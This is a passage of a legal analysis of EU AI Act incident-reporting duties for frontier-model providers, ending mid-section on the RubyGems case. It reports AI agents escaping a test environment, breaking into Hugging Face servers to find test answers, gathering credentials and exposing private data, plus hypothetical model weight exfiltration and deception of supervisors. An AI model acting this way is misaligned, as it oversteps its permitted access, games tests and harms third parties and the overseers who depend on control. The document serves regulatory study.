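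Section B of Annex I covers products such as cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Once these products are on sale, sector law governs them and Article 73 does not apply. The new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in them. A state that allows such tests must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before applying it. The manufacturer must then agree a test plan with the responsible authority, so the authority's silence presumably does not count as approval.

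Such a framework must include the duty to report serious incidents under Article 60(7), but can omit the condition that staff can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This is sensible because some decisions, such as when to brake, cannot be reversed after a crash.

In the vehicle sector, the AI Act requires more incident reporting before release than after it. Suppose Austria adopts a framework and a test car with an AI braking system injures a cyclist in Graz. The manufacturer has to report the injury under the AI Act. If the same system injures another cyclist after the car goes on sale, Article 73 does not apply, and any duty to report has to come from vehicle law.

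The amendments also added Article 75(1a), under which most reports go to the AI Office, with the same deadlines, when one company or corporate group made both the system and its model.

The Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Under the ordinary rule, the report goes to the country where the incident occurred. If a recruitment tool from a company whose legal representative is in Dublin discriminates against applicants in Lisbon, the Office informs the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) doesn't expressly require anyone to inform the Portuguese authority.

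For real-world tests of these systems, Article 60(7) still names the national authority as the recipient of incident reports, but the amendments make the AI Office exclusively competent for the systems. The Office is the more likely recipient because Article 75(1a) expressly overrides Article 73, but a company would be wise to inform both if a test subject is injured.

The AI Office can now follow up on such reports by inspecting business premises in the EU, ordering a company to explain its system and imposing daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refuses. The Commission has also drafted procedural rules, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

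### Does Article 73 have any effect before December 2027?

The amendments did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it has nobody to bind until the high-risk rules start.

The amending regulation contains some evidence that lawmakers saw it this way. According to recital 42, the August 2028 deadline for adding an equivalent of Article 73 to machinery law is meant to avoid a legal gap and match the start of those rules. If Article 73 had already applied to makers of AI-based products, removing machinery from its scope in July 2026 would have created such a gap. Lawmakers also gave the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after release. Without that monitoring, many providers would never learn of incidents they had to report.

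Real-world tests are a harder case. Article 60 was not postponed either, and it refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", which is already available. Companies also need to test their systems before the high-risk rules begin. So there is a decent argument that a company can already run a test under Article 60 and must report any serious incident that occurs during it.

The argument against is that Article 60 refers to "high-risk AI systems", and legally there are none yet. A practical objection is that until December 2027 a company can release triage software without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, so it has little reason to ask permission for a test. Some countries may not have an authority ready to receive the request, since delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for postponing those requirements.

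Article 73 therefore has almost no practical effect before December 2027. The likely exception is a test for which a company voluntarily gets approval under Article 60. If a patient is injured in that test, the company should report the injury, because it can hardly rely on Article 60 for permission and then deny that the reporting duty in Article 60(7) applies.

### Why most frontier-model tests fall outside these rules

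The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and assisting in surgery among its examples of high-risk AI uses. A company testing a frontier model before release usually wants to know something different, such as whether the model can break into computers or help someone make a weapon.

Such a test doesn't fit Article 60, for three reasons. A general-purpose model with a simple interface is not a high-risk system. The company does not intend to sell the model for hacking, so the test is not for the system's intended purpose. And the company is looking for dangerous abilities, not checking whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.

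The OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in was a test of this kind. Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable under the Act, but the duty to report it would have to come from Article 55 rather than Article 60.

Some real-world tests also fall outside Article 60. Suppose a company tests an unreleased agent by letting it run a small online shop in Belgium for a month, with real customers. This is a real-world test because the agent is doing the work it was built for outside a laboratory, but Article 60 does not apply because running a shop is not a high-risk use. If the agent sells a dangerous product and the buyer ends up in hospital, Article 60(7) does not require a report.

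Because the company can't use Article 60, it can't rely on the rule that a properly conducted real-world test is not a release. The AI Office could argue that the company has put the agent into service, and that under recital 97 the model inside it is now on the market. The company would answer that it was only testing, and that its experiment was not "testing in real-world conditions" as the Act defines it, because nobody was checking compliance with the Act. If that is right, Article 2(8) would still exempt it.

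The argument that an AI agent running a shop is only being tested follows the Act's wording. It would be more convincing if the shop had no real customers, because taking people's money for a month looks more like using the agent than testing it.

Frontier companies come under Article 60 when they test a high-risk product built on their models. If one of them asks ten schools to try an exam-marking assistant on real exams in 2028, it needs an approved plan and the pupils' consent, and must report serious incidents, probably to the AI Office.

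For other agents, a sandbox would be the closest thing to supervised testing. The amendments allow the AI Office to set one up for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which could include a frontier company's newest agent. But the Office doesn't have to set one up, and developers don't have to take part. The Office would also have to give priority to smaller companies.

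## Incident reports from providers of the most capable models

When a frontier model causes harm, any duty to report it under the AI Act normally comes from Article 55(1)(c). That provision is a single sentence, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out a procedure for complying with it.

For a model on sale in the EU, the provider has to report the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49), and should also report a serious security breach even if it harmed nobody. The provider probably does not have to report an incident with a wholly new model that is still in testing, although parts of the Commission's guidelines suggest that it does.

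### The wording of Article 55(1)(c)

The text, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, breaks down as follows:

- **"Keep track of"** means that the provider has to look for incidents. It cannot just wait for a victim's lawyer to write.
- **"Document"** means keeping a record of what happened, which the provider will need anyway if an investigation lasts for months.
- **"Report, without undue delay"** allows a delay only for a good reason. Waiting a day for server logs is probably fine, but waiting for the next board meeting is not.
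- **"To the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities"** makes the AI Office the recipient in every case. The Act does not explain when a national authority should get a copy. Sending one seems sensible if most of the harm happened in one country.
- **"Relevant information about serious incidents"** limits the report to what helps to explain the incident. It also brings in the definition in Article 3(49), with all its difficulties.
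- **"Possible corrective measures"** covers measures that the provider is still considering, so it cannot hold back the report until it has a fix.

Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers*, the reporting duty arises if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The article itself does not mention development at this point, and the difference matters for models still in testing.

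### The procedure in Commitment 9

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the reporting procedure in Commitment 9 of its safety chapter. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance but, according to its objectives, not "conclusive evidence".

To find incidents, a signatory must monitor its models after release and check outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell users, customers and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents. Their reports matter because a provider often can't see how another company's product uses its model.

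**The first report.** The initial report covers seven points:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and the victims
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's part in the incident
6. what the provider has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

The provider gives this information to the best of its knowledge and notes what it does not know yet. It can later add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It can also later report any related pattern from its monitoring, such as a series of near misses.

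**The deadlines.** The time limit for the first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

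The five-day category has no equivalent in Article 73. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. As under Article 73, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The periods are presumably counted in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. The Code also allows for "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

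These deadlines are outer limits too, so a company that understands an injury completely on the second day should not wait until the fifteenth.

While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send the final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, one set of reports can cover them all, but the first incident's deadlines apply.

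The signatory keeps its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The Code's reason for collecting information before anything goes wrong is that it is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time the signatory hears of an incident.

Smaller companies may be exempt from some of the Code's reporting commitments, but Article 55 has no such exemption, so a small provider of a model with systemic risk still has to report.

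### The Commission's template

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, three months after the duty began. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the form's fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires, and the Commission intends it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c).

The law firm act legal points out that the form has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three for a long incident. A provider can fix this by writing the status and the date of the first report at the top.

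The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with data-protection law, under which companies report data breaches without automatically facing sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because the AI Office can still use a report to look for violations of other duties, such as the duty to protect the model against theft.

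### Companies that signed and companies that did not

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 9. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in July 2025.

A company that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents, because the Act requires it. It does not have to meet the Code's deadlines, only to report "without undue delay". This freedom is limited in practice, because a company that takes six weeks to report a death will need a good explanation if most of its competitors report within ten days.

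The European Commission also expects non-signatories to report to the AI Office what measures they have taken instead, for instance by comparing these with the Code point by point. They may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine if the company has kept its commitments. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the matters that chapter covers.

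The Commission could go further and approve the Code by an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU.

There is little public evidence of how companies have organised their reporting. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for information about serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. A company can have a good procedure without publishing it, but outsiders then cannot check whether a particular incident should have been reported to the authorities.

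### One incident from break-in to final report

Suppose a company in Paris has signed the Code and released a frontier model in March 2026. A furniture shop in Lyon uses an agent built on the model to arrange deliveries. One customer's address is incomplete, so the agent breaks into a pharmacy's database to look it up, and overwrites some prescriptions. A patient then takes double the right dose of a blood thinner and is hospitalized.

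| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The agent breaks into the database | Nothing yet, because it does not know |
| 14 January | The patient goes into hospital | Still nothing, for the same reason |
| 20 January | The shop finds the break-in in its logs and tells the company | The periods start |
| 25 January | The company files its first report | This is the last day for the cybersecurity breach |
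| 27 January | The pharmacy tells the company about the patient | Add the injury to the report |
| 4 February | | Last day to report the injury, counting from 20 January |
| 22 February | The incident is still unresolved | First update due |
| 22 March | The incident is still unresolved | Second update due |
| 2 April | The pharmacy's records are correct again and the company has blocked the behaviour | The incident is resolved |
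| 1 June | | Final report due |

The Code counts from when the company learned of the model's involvement "in the incident", and the break-in and the overdose are most naturally one incident. The company could argue that it has until 11 February to report the injury, because it did not know about the patient until 27 January. It should still use the earlier date, particularly as it only has to add a few lines to an existing report.

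The company knew nothing for nine days, and the delay could easily have been longer. Arranging furniture deliveries is not a high-risk use, so the Act did not require the shop to report the break-in to the company or to an authority. If the shop had deleted the agent and changed its passwords without telling anyone, the AI Office might never have heard about the patient.

The company must keep the final report until at least June 2032.

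### Does the duty cover a model that is still in testing?

The agent in Lyon ran on a released model. If the same thing happened during a laboratory test of an unreleased model, the Code and Article 2(8) seem to conflict on whether the provider would have to report it. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", while Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines and the Code's glossary together suggest that a provider has to report incidents from the first day of pre-training. The guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, which can be many months before release. They also require the "governance mitigations" under Article 55(1) to continue throughout the lifecycle. The guidelines do not define that term, but the glossary's definition includes Commitment 9.

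Recital 115's reference to "development" adds some support, as does the Code's first recital, in which signatories recognise that the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market.

The case against rests on stronger sources. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude work before release, and guidelines, recitals and a voluntary code cannot override them. The Code's glossary itself gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation.

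The lifecycle language can also be read consistently with Article 2(8). Companies keep developing models after release, so recital 115 could mean harm from that later work. Some lifecycle duties also have to start early for practical reasons. For example, a provider must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model. No similar reason requires incident reports before release.

How this works out depends on what the company already sells.

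A company should report incidents involving a new version of a model it already markets. The new version comes from the same pre-training run, so under the guidelines it is already on the market and the exemption in Article 2(8) has ended. Similarly, the Code's references to a "model" for risk assessment generally include the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards, which are the most likely to cause problems in a test.

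Under the Commission's guidelines, later versions of a model remain the same model however much training the original provider adds. If another company does the training, it normally becomes the provider of a modified model once it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines set no such threshold for the original provider, so a provider that wanted a version with far more training to count as a new model would have to win that argument in court.

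If a model comes from a new pre-training run and no one outside the company has used it, the company probably doesn't have to report incidents involving it. Commentators disagree most about this case. Herbosch thinks OpenAI had to report its Hugging Face incident but warns that companies may not have to report future ones, whereas Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report even that one (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026).

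If the company already sells another frontier model, the AI Office could also argue that it must report serious incidents with all its frontier models, including unreleased ones. Article 55(1)(c) applies to "providers" and doesn't say that a marketed model must have caused the incident. However, this argument doesn't remove the problem of Article 2(8). It would also mean that if two companies ran the same test with the same result, only the one with an older model on sale would have to report it.

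The AI Office may still learn about the incident through a Model Report, the detailed safety report on each marketed model. A signatory must update this report if a serious incident or near miss with a *similar* model undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A successor in testing will often be similar enough. If an unreleased model escapes from a test environment and the marketed model has the same weakness, the signatory must revise the marketed model's report and give the Office access within five business days of approving the revision. This route is slower than an incident report because the Code requires the revision only within "a reasonable amount of time".

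A company that has never placed a model on the EU market is not a provider under Article 55 and has no duty to report incidents under it. However, if the company supplies a model to an American firm, and that firm sells a product built on the model in France, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the company to be its provider. The company can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU. The American firm then becomes the provider and takes on the reporting duty, though it may be badly placed to analyse the root cause of an incident with a model it did not train.

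Signatories committed to reporting incidents along the whole lifecycle of a model, and the Commission judges them mainly by whether they keep their commitments. If they don't report an incident involving a new model, the Commission might trust them less, even if the Act allows them not to report it. The Commission can fine them for not reporting only if this shows a breach of the Act itself.

### Security breaches and near misses

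Article 3(49) concerns *systems* and harm that has already happened, so a literal reading excludes the theft of a frontier model. The theft gives someone a dangerous tool but has not yet hurt anyone, and it probably does no serious harm to property because the owner can still use its own copy.

In its guidelines, the Commission treats an incident or malfunction of a frontier *model* as sufficient if it leads to one of the four harms. It also considers that the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the model copying its own weights, because, it says, such breaches may affect the other duties in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks and protect the model.

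This is sensible policy, but it is hard to find a basis for it in the Act. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" by a closed list of harms that does not include security breaches. The Code has the same weakness because its glossary gives priority to the Act's definition. A company could argue that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms. The category for breaches would still have a purpose under that reading, since it would shorten the deadline for reporting an attack that damages property from fifteen days to five.

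That argument might succeed in court, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it, because the Commission has already stated its view and the Code lists breaches separately from the harms. A signatory should report a serious breach within five days, and a non-signatory should report it promptly.

It is less clear whether the guidelines cover an attack *by* a model on somebody else's computers, because "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" could refer only to attacks on the provider. The Code is clearer, because its deadline applies if the model's involvement "led to" a serious breach, wherever the breach occurred. The guidelines' reference to systemic risk also supports reading them to cover such attacks.

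The Code does not require an incident report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Signatories take near misses into account when they assess risks, and may have to update their Model Report or review their general safety framework. If a serious incident happens later, the report on it should include any connected pattern of near misses.

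The table shows where the line falls for a released model.

| What happens | Under Article 3(49) alone | Under the Code and the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| The model gets into its own stored weights without permission but does not copy them | No report | Probably report within 5 days |
| The model tries to reach its weights, and access controls stop it | No report | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report |
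| The model breaks into a company's server and reads technical files | No report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| The model looks for a way into the server and finds none | No report | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report |

The second row follows from the Code's definition of exfiltration, which covers "access or transfer" and so does not require a copy. The fourth row is the most uncertain, because neither the Code nor the guidelines define a *serious* breach. Presumably, reading the passwords for a hospital network would be serious and reading an old manual on a test server would not.

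Much worrying behaviour will never lead to an incident report under these rules. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, places one episode of misbehaviour at OpenAI below the Act's threshold and argues that companies need a standard for such cases too. If a model repeatedly tries to deceive its supervisors and is caught each time, those attempts are valuable evidence about what may go wrong later. Under the Code, the provider decides whether this evidence changes its risk assessment.

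### The provider judges its own case

The provider also decides whether there is anything to report. It assesses whether its model was involved, whether the harm is serious, and when the incident is resolved, and each of these decisions affects a deadline.

Causation is the hardest part to judge. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every night for four months, becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, and spends three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. This is serious harm to health, and the provider has to report it if there is a reasonable likelihood that the model contributed, even indirectly. The man's family may blame the chatbot, while the provider may point out that he was already ill and that the model twice advised him to see a doctor. Nobody can rerun those four months without the chatbot, and the conversations that might settle the question are on the provider's servers.

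A company in this position has an interest in concluding that the link is too weak. Reporting an incident can lead to questions from the AI Office and perhaps to a lawsuit, while failing to report it harms the company only if somebody finds out.

There are still reasons for the arrangement. The provider has the logs, the model and the people who understand both. The most widely used chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will fall ill for unrelated reasons, so somebody has to sort the cases before they reach the AI Office. The Office could not read every conversation that had a bad outcome. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit.

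An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build up its own capacity to verify what companies tell it, for example about computing power and evaluation results. Incident reports are at least as hard to verify, because an evaluator can repeat a test but has nothing to check when an incident goes unreported.

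Other people can also tell the AI Office about an incident, which reduces the problem somewhat. The Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An engineer who thinks her employer has wrongly dismissed an incident can go to the Office herself. These channels are less useful for less dramatic incidents that few people know about, such as those recorded only in a log that a few people have read.

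A provider that decides against reporting should write down its reasons at the time, with the date and the evidence it had. Signatories already have to record their key decisions on systemic risk and show those records to the AI Office on request. The record also offers some legal protection, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a careful decision that turns out to be wrong may be neither intentional nor negligent.

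### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now require measures from a provider, such as new safeguards or the model's withdrawal from the market (Article 93), as well as request information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 15 million euros for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros and 3% of turnover for larger companies.

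Model evaluations could be particularly useful after an incident. If a provider claims that its model could not have caused a break-in, the AI Office can recreate the conditions and see what the model does. This works only if the provider has kept the version that was running at the time, which is another reason to preserve it.

The guidelines set out a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach, in which the Office expects providers of frontier models to volunteer information early. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. Such a briefing does not replace the formal report, because the guidelines treat voluntary information as separate from the duty in Article 55(1)(c).

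The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

News reports differed on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, linked that figure to questions about copyright. She confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the safety questions. Others had not, because the Commission was already in close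 contact with them.

The safety questions, as she described them, concerned these matters:

- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

These questions are mostly about prevention. The last one comes closest to incident reporting, because a company that does not monitor how people use its model will find few incidents. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents only later.

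Companies must answer the Office's questions. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv. Incorrect or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, so keeping an incident secret becomes much riskier once the Office asks about it directly.

Providers may still face enforcement over incidents from the first year, before the Commission could impose fines. The guidelines announce fines for providers that were "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. If a provider should have reported a death in March 2026 and still had not done so in August, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing.

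The guidelines apply the extra time for older models, which runs until 2 August 2027, to a model's entire lifecycle. This helps companies because the guidelines define a model broadly. For example, a company that released a model in May 2025 might release a much stronger version from the same pre-training run in December 2026. The guidelines would count both as the same model, so the company could argue that it does not have to report incidents with the new version until August 2027.

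That result follows from the Commission's own definition, although the Commission is very unlikely to have wanted it for a product that is among the most capable on the market. Anyone checking whether a company should have reported an incident in 2026 therefore needs to know when the company first released a model from that pre-training run, which the product's name or launch date may not show.

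## Applying the rules to incidents of 2026

Several frontier companies disclosed in 2026 that models under test had broken into other people's computers. OpenAI filed a formal report with the AI Office about its most serious known incident, the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and filed none about at least two others. The published facts mostly support those choices, but the case for filing the Hugging Face report was less clear-cut than the size of the break-in suggests.

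### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Agents built on those models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

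| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed | One internal team notices |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The people in charge don't realise what the agents have been doing |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing about the break-in |
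| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Not that its own agents did it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | Something is wrong on its own network |
| 20 July | The investigation reaches Hugging Face | Its agents broke in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | |

Agents running on OpenAI's Internal Model 1, a research model the company says it never meant to release, carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, repeated some of it and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

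The main victim was Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for its systems. They also got into four accounts on four other services, according to an update to OpenAI's (2026) first public statement. OpenAI's customers lost no data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited and notes that nobody suffered a physical injury.

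Nearly all of this is OpenAI's own account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check it, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated how the models behaved. OpenAI brought them in voluntarily. The EU rules don't require an independent investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out.

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If officials' accounts of an early briefing are right, the Commission knew about the intrusion by 21 July, a day after OpenAI did. Counting from 20 July, the Code of Practice required a formal report by 25 July. The filing date is not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline.

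### Two models, two answers

The six questions from the beginning have different answers for the two models.

| Question | Internal Model 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use military? | No | No |
| Is it research or pre-release work? | Probably | No, because OpenAI had released it |
| Has internal use begun? | Apparently not, only training and testing | Irrelevant after release |
| Is it a real-world test? | No | No |
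| Does a reporting duty apply? | Probably not | Yes |
| Is the harm serious enough? | Yes under the Code, doubtful under Article 3(49) | Disputed, because its agents did less of the damage |

The test was not a real-world test under the Act, because breaking into other companies was not OpenAI's intended purpose for either model. The fifth answer for Sol assumes that Sol counts as a model with systemic risk. This seems a safe assumption, since Sol is one of OpenAI's most capable products.

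On 21 July OpenAI called Internal Model 1 a "pre-release model", and a week later it corrected this to an "internal-only research prototype" that it never intended to release. The new label makes the work sound more like pure science, which could affect whether the research exemption in Article 2(6) applies.

Calling the model a research prototype probably does little to bring it under the scientific research exemption. OpenAI says it runs these evaluations partly to choose safeguards for deployment, which is product development. Article 2(8) is the exemption that fits, and it applies whether or not the model is called a prototype. It lasts longer for a prototype, because a model that never goes on sale can stay exempt until the company deletes it, provided nobody starts using it for real work.

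The origin of Internal Model 1 is uncertain. OpenAI says it trained the model by reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and calls it "comparable in scale" to Sol. Based on that description, OpenAI may have started from the same pre-training run that produced Sol or from a new one.

If the two models came from the same training run, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as a single model that was already on the market, and the exemption would have ended before the test began. The AI Office could ask OpenAI whether they did, and the answer would matter more than OpenAI's stated intentions.

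Sol's case is simpler because testing a model again after its release is not exempt. OpenAI had turned off some of Sol's safeguards for the test, but under the guidelines it was still the same model.

The only way Sol could still escape the rules is through the extra time given to older models. OpenAI could use this only if Sol shared a pre-training run with a model released before August 2025. OpenAI filed a report, which suggests that it didn't try to.

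### Was the harm serious enough?

The intrusion fits none of the four harms in Article 3(49) comfortably, even though it was plainly a bad one.

- **Death or serious harm to health.** Nobody was hurt.
- **Critical infrastructure.** A site for sharing AI models is important to developers, but it is hard to put it in the same category as a power grid. The disruption also doesn't appear to have been irreversible.
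- **Fundamental rights.** The private data may have included personal data, so on a literal reading a breach of data-protection law might count. But the Commission's draft guidance is interested in large-scale interference. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. A limited amount of private data is a long way from that.
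- **Property or the environment.** Hugging Face had to clean up and secure its systems, but nothing suggests that it lost the use of its servers.

The better basis for a report is the separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches in the Code and the Commission's guidelines. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control over several groups of another company's servers, which is a serious breach by any sensible definition.

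Causation is a further problem. Internal Model 1 drove the main intrusion, so most of the damage would presumably have happened without Sol. On a strict view of causation, one could therefore argue that Sol, the only model covered by a reporting duty, caused only the last part of the harm, the public exposure of private test data. That exposure alone might not count as a serious breach.

The Code covers a model's *involvement* in an incident, and this was one incident. A provider's report about Sol's agents would also be strange if it left out why they were at Hugging Face. But much of the duty then depends on a model that did little of the damage.

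### Did OpenAI owe the report?

In October, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argued in Lawfare that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI's published facts support both halves of that conclusion. A released model, Sol, took part in a serious breach, so OpenAI had a duty as a provider and, at least under the Code, an incident to report. If OpenAI had run the same test with Internal Model 1 alone, the agents could have done almost identical damage to the same servers, but the duty might well not have applied. OpenAI did not include Sol in order to satisfy European law, so to that extent the AI Office was entitled to a report only by chance.

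The opposing view is that OpenAI owed nothing because it was testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). This describes Article 2(8) well for a new model, but it is too broad for the whole case. The exemption covers testing *before* a model reaches the market, and Sol was already on the market.

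Someone arguing more carefully that there was no duty to report would concede that the Act covers Sol and rely instead on the closed list of harms in Article 3(49). This argument would be awkward for OpenAI to make, because it committed to reporting serious breaches when it signed the Code.

On balance, OpenAI was right to report. It probably had a duty to do so under the Act, and it fairly clearly had one under the Code.

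The intrusion came just before the Commission gained its power to fine. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade body for smaller technology companies, called the timing an "uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### Does an escape put a model on the market?

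The Commission has another way to apply the Act to Internal Model 1, and if it works, the difference between the two models matters much less. According to 黃, an unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official's reason was that Hugging Face serves customers in the EU.

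The argument is appealing because the exemption exists to let companies experiment in private, and this experiment was no longer private once it reached someone else's servers.

This theory has little basis in the text, however. A company places a model on the market by *supplying* it, and Internal Model 1 reached Hugging Face without OpenAI supplying it. The only exception to the testing exemption that Article 2(8) mentions is real-world testing, and this test doesn't meet the definition of that term. A model can also affect the EU market without being on it.

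Other EU law also distinguishes between supplying a product and losing control of it. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel says that under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. The AI Act doesn't answer that question, and Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

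The Commission also repeated to Soares its view that providers must assess and reduce risk throughout a model's lifecycle. This view is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8) when the model is wholly new.

The Commission may have an easier case to bring. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. For a company that already sells a frontier model, that argument can start from the released model. If Sol could take part in a break-in, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI assessed that risk properly before and after it began selling the model.

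A case about risk assessment could succeed without anyone deciding whether OpenAI had to file an incident report, so the first formal proceedings under these rules may leave that question unresolved.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

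OpenAI agreed that its agents had used the registry, but said they had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a flaw, but did not deny it.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had submitted no formal incident report. Soares writes that Brussels had "admitted" OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. The spokesperson's reported words confirm that there was no report, but not that the Act required one. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

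The incident involved no military use. Soares describes the agents as having escaped a testing environment, so the pre-release exemption is available only if they ran on an unreleased model. Euractiv doesn't name the model. OpenAI was training several research models in May, but that doesn't show that one of them was responsible.

Fortunately, the model matters only if there was a reportable harm, and here the answer depends on whose account is right:

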